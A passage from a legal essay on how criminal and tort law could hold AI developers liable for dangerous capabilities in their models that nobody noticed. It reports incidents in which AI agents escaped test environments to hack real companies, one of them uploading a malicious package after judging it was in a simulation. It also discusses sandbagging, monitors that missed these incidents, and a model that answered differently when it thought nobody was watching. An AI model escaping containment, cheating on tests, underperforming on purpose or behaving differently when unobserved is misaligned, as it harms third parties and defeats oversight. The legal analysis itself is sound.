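In version 3, the people who received the warning also ran the company. In a large developer, the people who test a model, the people who store it and the people who decide what to do with it may hardly know one another. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, calls this the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to an AI system that it is hard to identify one who is responsible. Coco discusses war crimes and persecution, for which courts try individuals. If the defendant is a company instead, the court has to decide whose mental state to consider.

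According to Tech Policy Press, the American rule of respondeat superior holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for the company's benefit. Courts generally also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, however junior the employee is.

English courts traditionally asked whether the guilty person was the company's "directing mind and will," which usually meant a director or someone with a director's powers. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one of Tesco's hundreds of stores did not qualify. The rule made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because their directors were further from the work.

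Parliament has since relaxed this rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty if a senior manager commits an economic crime such as fraud while acting within the scope of their authority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this approach to crimes in general. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the business or in deciding how to manage it. The head of a developer's security testing could qualify, but an engineer on the testing team would not.

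Neither the American rule nor the English one helps much when several people each know a harmless-looking part of the truth. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report withdrawals by a customer who repeatedly took out more than that amount at one time by handing a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts, reasoning that companies divide up their work and should not be able to escape liability by dividing up their knowledge too.

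To convict the bank, the jury needed some evidence of fault in addition to the employees' collective knowledge, because the offense required the bank to have acted willfully. The jury could find willfulness if an employee had deliberately broken the rule or if the bank as an organization had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

Later courts have been wary of collective knowledge. In a 2009 tobacco case, the D.C. Circuit doubted that anyone could prove a company's intent to deceive by combining the states of mind of different employees. A year later, it rejected a collective knowledge instruction in a civil fraud case against a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation. The instruction would have allowed the jury to combine pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who did not know what their colleagues were doing. Neither decision binds the First Circuit,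 and the second interpreted a particular fraud statute, but they make collective knowledge an uncertain basis for convicting an AI developer.

The doctrine's defenders can still say that some faults belong to an organization. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, note that companies can face charges when defective procedures cause harm that is hard to trace to one person's wrongdoing. A developer with no system for passing test results to the people who decide whether to keep a model may be seriously at fault, even if each employee behaved reasonably. But that fault is a failure to learn something, and calling it knowledge obscures what the company did wrong.

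### Treating the model as an employee

According to Tech Policy Press, law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that when a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the firm's own, much as it does an employee's. Because software has no guilty mind to attribute to the firm, courts would infer the firm's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct.

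Darryl Slabe, who wrote the essay, calls this an elegant repair but prefers a new offense based on the company's failure to prevent harm. Under Diamantis's approach, the quality of a company's precautions would not affect its guilt. A pattern might also be hard to prove, since investigating what AI agents did can be complicated and expensive.

A latent capability raises a more basic difficulty, because if the model has never broken into a hardened network, there is no pattern from which to infer anything. The proposal could matter in version 4 if the signs that the team saw were themselves conduct. If the model had got past the defenses of the developer's own test networks on 50 occasions, and the company had automatically reset the network each time, a court might say that the company was behaving like one that knew what its model could do, even if no employee had thought about it. One success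 with no reaction from anybody would not support the same inference.

### Logs that nobody had read

Companies record much more about their models than anyone reads. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began searching 141,006 stored hacking-test runs for similar problems. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had known that the test machines could reach the internet. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

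Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed a fourth intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The intrusion happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it in August, when it found transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial pass had flagged. It found no further incidents as severe as these.

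Anthropic already knew that its models could hack, since it was testing that ability, but it did not know that they had attacked real companies. The methods were simple, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the transcripts would not have shown that any of the models could break into a hardened network. The episode does show that a company can hold a complete written record of an important event for months without any employee knowing about it.

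An unread log is probably not knowledge under any existing rule. Respondeat superior requires an employee who knows. Even in *Bank of New England*, the court added together what employees knew, not what the bank had on file. The log is a means of knowledge, like the unopened parcel in *Warner*, and failing to read it becomes willful blindness only if somebody strongly suspected what it contained. Treating unread logs as knowledge would be harsh on companies that keep good records, because a company that deleted every transcript would have nothing on file for a court to attribute to it.

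The episode would be more useful to a prosecutor trying to prove carelessness. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts by hand, but Anthropic found three of the four incidents within about a day of looking. It said monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner, and it encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. A developer that still does not search its logs has had a fairly clear warning that they may contain surprises, but such a general warning gives it little reason to believe that a particular log contains a particular ability.

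The harder case is a log that only software has processed. Suppose a monitoring program had flagged the model's break-in to a hardened test network and sent an alert to an inbox that nobody checked. Under present law the program is a tool, not an employee, so there is still no human knowledge to attribute to the company. But the company chose to have software review its logs, and it seems odd to let the company benefit from that choice. A legislature could sensibly treat a company as knowing whatever its monitoring systems have reported to it, perhaps after allowing a few days for someone to read the alert.

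Such a rule would depend on the monitors being good enough. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the three incidents it studied in depth. The model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

### What a model writes about its own abilities

In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and fifteen real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had written that on the real internet this would be an actual attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation and went ahead.

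If a model can write an accurate warning about its own conduct, it could presumably write one about its abilities. Its transcripts might include "I can get into this network" months before any employee suspects that it can. A prosecutor who found that sentence would want to treat it as the company's knowledge. As Slabe points out, existing law provides no way to do this, because a model is neither an employee nor a senior manager and has no guilty mind in the legal sense. Diamantis's proposal would not clearly change this, because it relies on what a system repeatedly does, not on what it writes.

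Such a sentence may also be unreliable. In July, Anthropic accepted that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When asked afterward about possible harm, the model was also more likely to admit it if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

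A model's statement that it can break into a network is therefore weak evidence that it can, and a statement that it can't is no better. A record of the model breaking into one would be far stronger evidence. Once a human has read either, the ordinary rules apply. The statement might give the reader a reason to test the model, while the record could give the reader knowledge of the capability.

### The team that saw signs

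The outcome of version 4 depends first on what the team understood. Suppose one engineer watched the model break into a hardened test network and realized what it had done. An American court would probably attribute that knowledge to the company, even if the people in charge never heard about it. The defense would answer that no single person both knew about the ability and decided to keep the model. That argument might work for a crime such as fraud, where somebody has to make the false statement. It is weaker for possession, because the company has the model continuously, whichever employee is looking after it.

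In England the company would have a good defense unless the engineer's manager also knew, counted as a senior manager, and had enough control over the model to commit the offense personally.

The word "signs" suggests something less than full understanding. A team that noticed some surprisingly good hacking advice while testing the model's programming skills would have had only a suspicion, so attributing the team's state of mind to the company would give the company only a suspicion as well. If the signs were strong and the team deliberately looked no further, the team may have been willfully blind, and an American court could attribute that willful blindness to the company. If the team thought the matter belonged to someone else, it was at most careless.

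Collective knowledge would be necessary only if the signs were scattered among different people. One team might have seen the model find a flaw in a login system, another might have seen it move from one machine to the next, and a third might have known that the test network was as well defended as a bank's. Together, these observations might suggest that the model could break into a hardened network, but somebody would still have had to infer it. The teller in *Bank of New England* had all the checks at once and needed only arithmetic to work out whether they came to more than $10,000. Inferring a new ability from three unrelated observations is closer to research, and a court that treated the company as having done it would be attributing to the company knowledge that nobody had.

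The result could be different if the people in charge had arranged not to be told. Kennedy's dissent in *Jewell* gives the example of an innkeeper who believes there is gambling in his back room and deliberately stays out. An executive who suspects that a model is dangerous and tells the testing team to send its reports only to the legal department is in much the same position. Nothing in version 4 suggests such an instruction, but a prosecutor would ask why the team's observations went no further.

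## Liability without knowledge

A legislature can avoid these problems of proof by creating an offense that does not require knowledge. If the example law were such an offense, the prosecutor would have to prove only that the developer had the model without a license and that the model could break into a hardened network. Courts have accepted laws like this for drugs, weapons, food and pollution. They have not yet had to apply one to a model's hidden abilities, so conclusions about AI developers are inferences from those cases.

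### Drugs, a stun device and hand grenades

The harshest rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint* (1922). A federal indictment accused the defendants of unlawfully selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves. A lower court dismissed it because it did not allege that they knew what the substances were. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a seller need not know what the drugs were and that punishing someone ignorant of the facts did not violate due process. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had judged the danger worse. Sellers therefore had to find out, at their own risk, what they were selling. In the Canadian terms this is absolute liability, although the offense carried up to five years in prison.

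English courts have applied much the same rule to possessing weapons. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men had an electrical stun device, which is a prohibited weapon in England, and said they had taken it for a flashlight. The trial judge ruled that this was no defense, so they pleaded guilty, and the Court of Appeal upheld their convictions. The court followed an earlier decision about a canister of CS gas, in which the judges had worried that a gangster could claim he thought his violin case held a violin.

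The men in *Deyemi* knew they had the object and were wrong only about what it could do. The developer in the example case is in nearly the same position, so an English court that followed *Deyemi* would convict it in every version of the case. But a court would probably follow *Deyemi* only if it thought Parliament had meant to treat such models as strictly as weapons.

*United States v. Freed* (1971) often appears alongside *Balint*, but it is less strict toward defendants. Prosecutors had charged the defendants with possessing unregistered hand grenades. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to prove they knew the grenades were unregistered, since hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that keeping hand grenades is not innocent. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the government still had to prove they knew the objects were grenades. *Freed*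 would therefore defeat the defense of a developer that knew its model could break into hardened networks but said it had not realized it needed a license, though it would not help convict a developer that had never noticed the ability.

### Grenades or rifles

The Supreme Court reasoned in *Staples* that people who hold grenades are on notice that strict regulation is likely, while owners of ordinary rifles are not. Whether a frontier developer is more like the grenade holder or the rifle owner depends largely on what it could have expected its models to be able to do.

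Developers have been able to foresee much more since an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when AI agents running on the models escaped the test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. According to Tech Policy Press, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that around 700 agents took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June and that staff on duty decided not to stop the test. A month before that, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

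OpenAI already knew its models could hack, so this case did not involve an unnoticed ability. But any company training a comparable model now has good reason to expect that it might break into other people's computers and that governments will want to regulate it. In this respect, the company is much more like someone holding a grenade than someone who inherits a rifle.

The rifle comparison is better in other ways. A grenade is made to explode, whereas most of what a general-purpose model does is harmless, and its dangerous abilities are hard to separate from its useful ones. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with models that find flaws in sophisticated or simple code. He thinks they differ in how much risk they pose, with no deep conceptual boundary between them. Dangerous abilities may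 also become common. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open models from China would match Anthropic's newest hacking model within a year and a half. If that happens, many ordinary businesses will hold such models, and courts may find it harder to treat possession itself as a warning.

A frontier developer may be most like the drug seller in *Balint*, who worked in a trade where dangerous goods were common but might not have known that a particular packet contained one. Taft's rule made some sense for that seller because he could have had a chemist examine the packet. A developer can run good tests and still miss a dangerous capability. Notice of that risk therefore justifies requiring a developer to test, but it is a poor reason to convict one that did test and found nothing.

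### Company officers

Senior executives can be guilty of some public welfare offenses without knowing about the violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, sold them under its own label, and shipped some that were mislabeled or adulterated. The jury had convicted him even though it could not agree on whether the company was guilty.

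In *United States v. Park* (1975), government inspectors found signs of rodents in a supermarket chain's Baltimore warehouse. John Park, president of the 36,000-employee chain, had relied on subordinates to clean the warehouse. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. As Tech Policy Press notes, an officer has a defense if he can show he was powerless to prevent the violation.

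If Congress extended this rule to frontier models, a chief executive could be guilty of possessing a forbidden model that nobody at the company had recognized. Her defense would be weak in version 2, because she could have ordered better tests. In version 1 she would argue that nobody could have prevented the violation, and the Court said in *Park* that the law does not demand the impossible. A prosecutor could reply that she was free not to train the model. That reply would make the "powerless" defense almost meaningless, since Park could also have prevented rats in his warehouse by not selling food.

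### Drugs in secondhand jeans

In *State v. Blake* (2021), the Washington Supreme Court held that the legislature may not punish some kinds of unknowing possession. After police arrested Shannon Blake, a jail officer found a small bag of methamphetamine in the coin pocket of her jeans. Blake said that a friend had bought the jeans secondhand and given them to her two days earlier, and that she had not known about the drugs. Possession was a felony with a maximum of five years in prison, and the prosecution did not have to prove that she knew. Washington's courts had allowed defendants to avoid conviction by proving that their possession was unwitting. Five of the nine justices held that the law still violated due process because it made innocent and entirely passive conduct a felony.

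A developer would have trouble relying on *Blake*. Training a model takes months of deliberate work, and selling or releasing it is also an act, as selling drugs was in *Balint*. The decision would be more useful to someone who downloaded a model for another purpose and left it on a hard drive. *Blake* is binding only in Washington. In 2012 the Florida Supreme Court upheld a drug law that required defendants to raise ignorance of what a substance was as a defense, although prosecutors still had to prove that the defendant knew the substance was there.

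Even so, *Blake* shows that a defense can fail to save a law. The majority objected that the state could convict someone of a felony when she had done nothing, even though she might be able to prove her innocence. This reasoning would have less force against a law that fined companies.

### Proving that one took care

The Canadian rule is milder because careful defendants are acquitted. It comes from *R v Sault Ste-Marie* (1978). The city of Sault Ste. Marie had hired a company to dispose of its garbage, and the company used a site about 20 feet from a stream. Waste seeped into the water, and Ontario charged the city with causing or permitting the pollution. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the city could raise a due-diligence defense, and it ordered a new trial because the earlier one had not examined the city's precautions.

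An accused can establish the defense by proving either that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the violation or that it reasonably believed in facts that would have made its conduct innocent. A developer could argue that it tested as well as anyone could, or that its tests gave it good reason to believe the model could not break into a hardened network. For a company, the court considered whether those in charge had set up a proper system to prevent the offense and taken reasonable steps to make it work. The defense would therefore fail if a developer had an excellent testing policy that nobody followed.

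Justice Dickson presumed that public welfare offenses in Canada belong to this middle category. A court treats one as an absolute liability offense only if the law's wording, subject and penalty, and the rest of the regulations, indicate that the legislature intended it. In a 1985 case about driving with a suspended license, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a law cannot combine absolute liability with imprisonment. In 1991 it allowed a law to require companies accused of misleading advertising to prove that they had taken care, even though the maximum sentence was five years in prison.

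### A crime of failing to prevent harm

In August 2026, Darryl Slabe proposed a corporate offense for AI, with a similar defense. He was responding to the Hugging Face intrusion, which he thought would plainly have been a crime if humans had done it.

Under Slabe's proposal in Tech Policy Press, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe took this structure from a British offense created in 2023, under which a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He describes his version as, in substance,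 a negligence offense in which the defendant has to prove it was careful.

Slabe considered making the offense absolute and decided against it. He thought that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He would accept liability without fault for less serious wrongs, such as a missed reporting deadline or a skipped audit.

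A trial over an incident like the one at Hugging Face would be largely about the safeguards. The June alert and the earlier observations would be strong evidence for the prosecution. The defense would answer that these warnings looked more alarming afterward than they did at the time. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight." Jurors would have to decide what a careful company would have done in June, which is difficult when they already know what happened in July.

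Unlike possession, Slabe's offense requires harm. A developer that kept a dangerous model on a server for six months would not commit it unless the model hurt someone. This makes the offense fairer to a developer that did not know what it held, but less useful for preventing the first disaster.

### Compensation without fault

After the intrusion, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing it. A lawsuit would have been about money rather than condemning the company. Strict liability in tort, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, is therefore easier to justify than a criminal conviction without such proof.

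In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make developers of frontier models pay for catastrophes their models caused, regardless of fault. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Its definition of a frontier model includes the ability to cause harm on this scale, whether or not the developer knew of that ability.

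The bill also says it is no defense that the model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design." The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains the reasoning. Victims cannot prove carelessness when the company holds the training and testing records, and a developer that expects to pay for harm has a strong reason to make its models safe before release.

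A latent capability might still help a developer that publishes its model's weights. The bill makes such a developer pay for harm caused by other people's modified versions for five years, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The developer could argue that it could not have foreseen what an undiscovered ability would do. A victim would answer that anyone could foresee hacking by an advanced model, even if nobody had seen this one do it. The victim seems to have the better argument, because the bar on using unexpected behavior as a defense would mean very little if developers could make the same argument by calling the harm unforeseeable.

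Besides compensation, the bill would let a state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the model disrupted critical infrastructure. These penalties would punish companies without proof of fault, so some of the objections to absolute criminal liability apply to them even though they are civil.

The bill builds on a doctrine that American courts already use for activities such as blasting with dynamite. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Courts are reluctant to extend the doctrine to new activities, and they usually do not apply it to a manufacturer that has already sold the dangerous object. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro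 (2026) argues that they should apply it to advanced AI anyway, because even careful developers cannot remove the risk to computer systems. He admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data.

### Near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gives the fullest argument for applying this doctrine to AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out how little a court examines in an ordinary negligence case. If he hits someone with his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have built the model at all. Those tests may not be good enough, and he wants developers to have a financial reason to do better or to wait.

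Ordinary damages cannot do this for the worst disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial, and some suffer serious side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the much larger disaster that a similar system might have caused. This works only if near misses are common. If there were 1,000 for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could reflect harms 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure, but they would fall far short if there were only ten.

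The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the kind of near miss Weil had in mind, but it exposes a weakness in his plan. A court can award punitive damages only if somebody sues, and the victim preferred to cooperate. The criminal offense Slabe proposes would avoid this problem, since a prosecutor does not need the victim to bring a claim.

Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required coverage would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer can only price the capabilities it knows about, so a developer whose tests missed an intrusion ability would probably carry too little coverage.

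### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks negligence should remain the main rule. Weil has argued that negligence law cannot cover harms that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too high. He cites a Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior. Developers have instead argued that their precautions were reasonable.

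He is more worried that strict liability would suppress useful abilities. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner goes on to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it might stop offering good programming lessons to anyone. A medical model that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis raises the same problem.

Weil replies to this objection that developers and their customers should be willing to keep going as long as the benefits exceed the expected cost of liability, and should slow down when they do not. But Ramakrishnan points out that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models, so they may slow down too soon. Weil has proposed subsidies to make up the difference. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because even a heavily subsidized company would save money by disabling the functions most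 likely to get it sued. Kevin Frazier feared that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, and Weil answered him in *The case for AI liability* (2025).

This objection is weaker for a latent capability, because a developer cannot disable a capability it does not know about and the public gets no benefit from one that nobody uses. Strict liability for latent capabilities would mostly affect whether developers train and release very capable models and how much they spend on safety. It could still deter some useful models, but it would give developers less reason to withhold any particular service.

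Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy also supports negligence liability. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion in damage, and three safety programs the developer could buy. The table adds the expected costs, treating each program's price as its total cost.

| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to a developer that must always pay | Expected cost to society |
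|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 percent | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic program because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under a negligence rule, if the developer expects a court to excuse anyone who bought the advanced program, it will buy that one, since $50 million removes the risk of liability. But if the court would excuse only buyers of the comprehensive program, the developer would save money by buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. In this example, negligence therefore does better than strict liability but does not guarantee that the developer will choose the program that is best for society.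 Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone cannot handle such risks and that governments must regulate developers in advance.

Negligence law also generally does not protect people against purely financial losses, so a company whose network a model broke into might have no claim even against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts borrow from computer-crime law and recognize a duty not to carelessly release agents that do things that would be crimes if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, so victims would not always need expert evidence about the developer's safety work.

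### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, while rules from 1985 continue to govern earlier products.

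Both sets of rules contain a defense for defects that science could not detect at the time. Under the new directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research, provided it was accessible. The directive lets member states withdraw the defense for some kinds of product.

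An English court read the defense narrowly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions at a time when the authority could not identify which bags of blood carried the virus. The judge rejected the defense because scientists already knew that some donated blood was infected. On this reading, the defense covers dangers that nobody knew existed, but not known dangers that nobody could detect in a particular item. By late 2026, AI developers knew that general-purpose models could acquire hacking skills without special training. A court that followed the English judge might therefore refuse the defense to any frontier developer, though his decision does not bind courts in the EU.

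Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot recover for property or data used exclusively for professional purposes. If a model broke into a hospital's network, a patient harmed because equipment failed might have a claim, but the hospital would not. The patient would also have to persuade the court that an undisclosed hacking ability made the model less safe than people were entitled to expect.

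### Three developers who found nothing

The developers in versions 1, 2 and 5 tested their models and saw no sign of the ability. The table assumes that the model had the ability all along and that, where a rule depends on harm, the harm was of a kind the rule covers.

| Rule | Version 1: thorough tests | Version 2: cheap tests | Version 5: sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute criminal liability, as in *Balint* and *Deyemi* | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
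| Criminal liability with a defense of due care, as in *Sault Ste-Marie* | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Depends on the checks for sandbagging |
| Slabe's failure-to-prevent offense | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Depends on the checks and other safeguards |
| Strict civil liability, as Weil and the Future of Life Institute propose | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Negligence | Probably does not pay | Pays if better care would have prevented the harm | Depends on the checks for sandbagging |
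| EU Product Liability Directive | Pays if any accessible method would have worked | Pays if any accessible method would have worked | Pays if any accessible method would have worked |

Absolute criminal liability is hardest to defend in version 1. The developer did what a conscientious company would do, and the only sure way to avoid the offense was not to train a general-purpose model. A legislature that wants to prevent such training should ban it or require a license for it, so that companies know in advance what the law forbids. Strict civil liability is easier to accept, because somebody has to bear the cost of the break-in, and the developer made money from the model while the victim did not.

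The European defense could also fail to protect a careful developer. If the outsiders' training method was already available when the developer put the model on the market, the defect was discoverable, even if the developer had tried several other reasonable methods. Under the Canadian rule, the same developer could win because reasonable care does not require trying every method.

In version 2, the result may depend on whether a court is deciding guilt or compensation. If better tests would also have found nothing, a victim suing for negligence would probably lose, because more careful testing would not have prevented the break-in. But the developer could still be guilty under a Canadian-style possession offense, since it would have to prove that it took all reasonable care, and it plainly did not.

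The developer in version 5 would have the burden of proof under both the Canadian rule and Slabe's proposal. The low scores would not be enough, so it would need records showing that it had checked for sandbagging, for example by training the model on realistic break-ins. In a negligence case, the victim would instead have to prove that the checks were inadequate. If neither side could show whether the right kind of training would have worked, the developer would probably win.

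## Whether the rules discourage testing, and what discovery requires

In version 2 of the example case, the developer ran only cheap tests. It saved money and avoided learning the one fact that could have made it guilty under a law that requires knowledge. A rule meant to protect honest ignorance can therefore give a company a reason to stay ignorant. For decades, chemical manufacturers have faced the same choice about how much to test. The law also has to specify what a company must do if it does find out, and how quickly. Laws on pathogens and illegal images already do this, but they were not written with trained models in mind, so applying them to AI is an inference.

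### Chemicals that nobody tested

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that American tort law made ignorance the rational choice for manufacturers. Someone who sues over a cancer has to produce research showing that the product can cause it. If the manufacturer has never studied the question, usually nobody else has either, and the case fails. A manufacturer that does study it may produce evidence against itself. Wagner called these two effects "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge."

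Some states give a complete defense to a company whose testing was as good as the science of the day allowed, but Wagner thought companies could not rely on this defense. The person suing usually chooses the state. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses the defense and its bad test results can be used against it.

Wagner relied on a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which found no toxicity information for about 80 percent of some 48,500 largely unregulated chemicals. The figure was 38 percent for pesticide ingredients and 25 percent for drug ingredients, which generally needed testing and government approval before sale. These numbers fit Wagner's argument but do not prove that liability law caused the gap. Testing one chemical for cancer risk cost $2 million to $4 million and did little to help sell it, so many companies would have skipped the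 testing anyway.

Some of the ignorance was unintentional. Wagner cites research on nine companies that found that when many departments share the design of a product, officials may wrongly assume someone else has checked its safety. Something similar could happen at a large AI developer, and changing the penalty would not help much if no one there had the job of testing for intrusion.

Wagner was writing about proof of causation in civil cases, and she thought her argument might not hold for harms that appear immediately, because their cause is easier to prove. A network break-in is usually that kind of harm. Investigators might identify the model from its logs within days, without any research by the developer. But a criminal law that requires knowledge would still protect a developer that didn't know about the capability, even if everyone agreed that its model caused the break-in.

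Her remedy had three levels. If a manufacturer had not done minimal testing, courts would presume that its product caused the harm unless it proved otherwise. If it had done a full set of state-of-the-art tests and found the product safe, it would be immune. Between the two, the ordinary rules would apply. Wagner (2022) returned to the problem in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* and argued that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate widespread harms they have chosen not to learn about.

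A version of this for AI could presume that a developer knew about an ability if it had not run basic tests for it. The developer in version 1 would be safe, and the developer in version 2 would have to prove that it did not know. This would be easier to defend for a civil fine than for a crime with a long prison sentence, given how the judges in *Lambert* reacted to making a defendant prove his ignorance. The presumption would also need to be updated often. Wagner wanted a scientific panel to define minimal testing and a grace period of five to ten years, but methods for drawing out a model's abilities can change within months.

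### A duty to report what testing finds

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of their chemicals presents a substantial risk. EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the agency had received 25,222 initial notices by mid-December 2025. Many companies told the agency that they had responded to the findings by warning workers, changing how they made the product, or ending production.

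The duty applies to information a company has. EPA's FAQ page *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* explains that the law is not meant to compel searches. But EPA treats a company as knowing whatever a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know, and it does not excuse negligence or intentional avoidance. This standard is much broader than willful blindness under *Global-Tech*.

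EPA can separately order companies to test their chemicals. Wagner was unimpressed by how EPA had used this power, citing a government audit which found that by 1989 it had received complete test data for only six chemicals. She also thought reporting could leave a company worse off, since one that volunteered bad results could expect demands for more tests or restrictions on sales, while one that had never tested would probably escape attention. Wagner (2004) complained more broadly that under existing laws, those who assess the harm they may be causing are penalized with more regulation. EPA says that nearly all section 8(e) reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests.

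The best-known enforcement case concerned DuPont and PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon products. According to EPA (2013), DuPont had studied pregnant workers by 1981 and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. EPA learned of this only in March 2001, when a lawyer in a class action against the company sent the agency the documents. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million to settle eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e), and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) said this was the largest civil administrative penalty in its history.

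The penalty could have been far larger. The theoretical maximum for withholding the 1981 data was $183.8 million, based on a daily fine for almost twenty years. But EPA worried that a judge might count only the five years before its complaint, which would have reduced the maximum to about $16.6 million. If the judge also doubted that the missing data had directly disrupted the agency's work, the figure could have been lower still.

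DuPont got into trouble for withholding results it already had. If it had never studied its pregnant workers, it would have had no 1981 data to withhold. Similarly, developers could avoid a duty to report dangerous model abilities by not testing for them, unless the law also required testing. AI laws that require developers to report incidents may not cover abilities found in testing, because nothing may have gone wrong yet.

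### What a test costs under each rule

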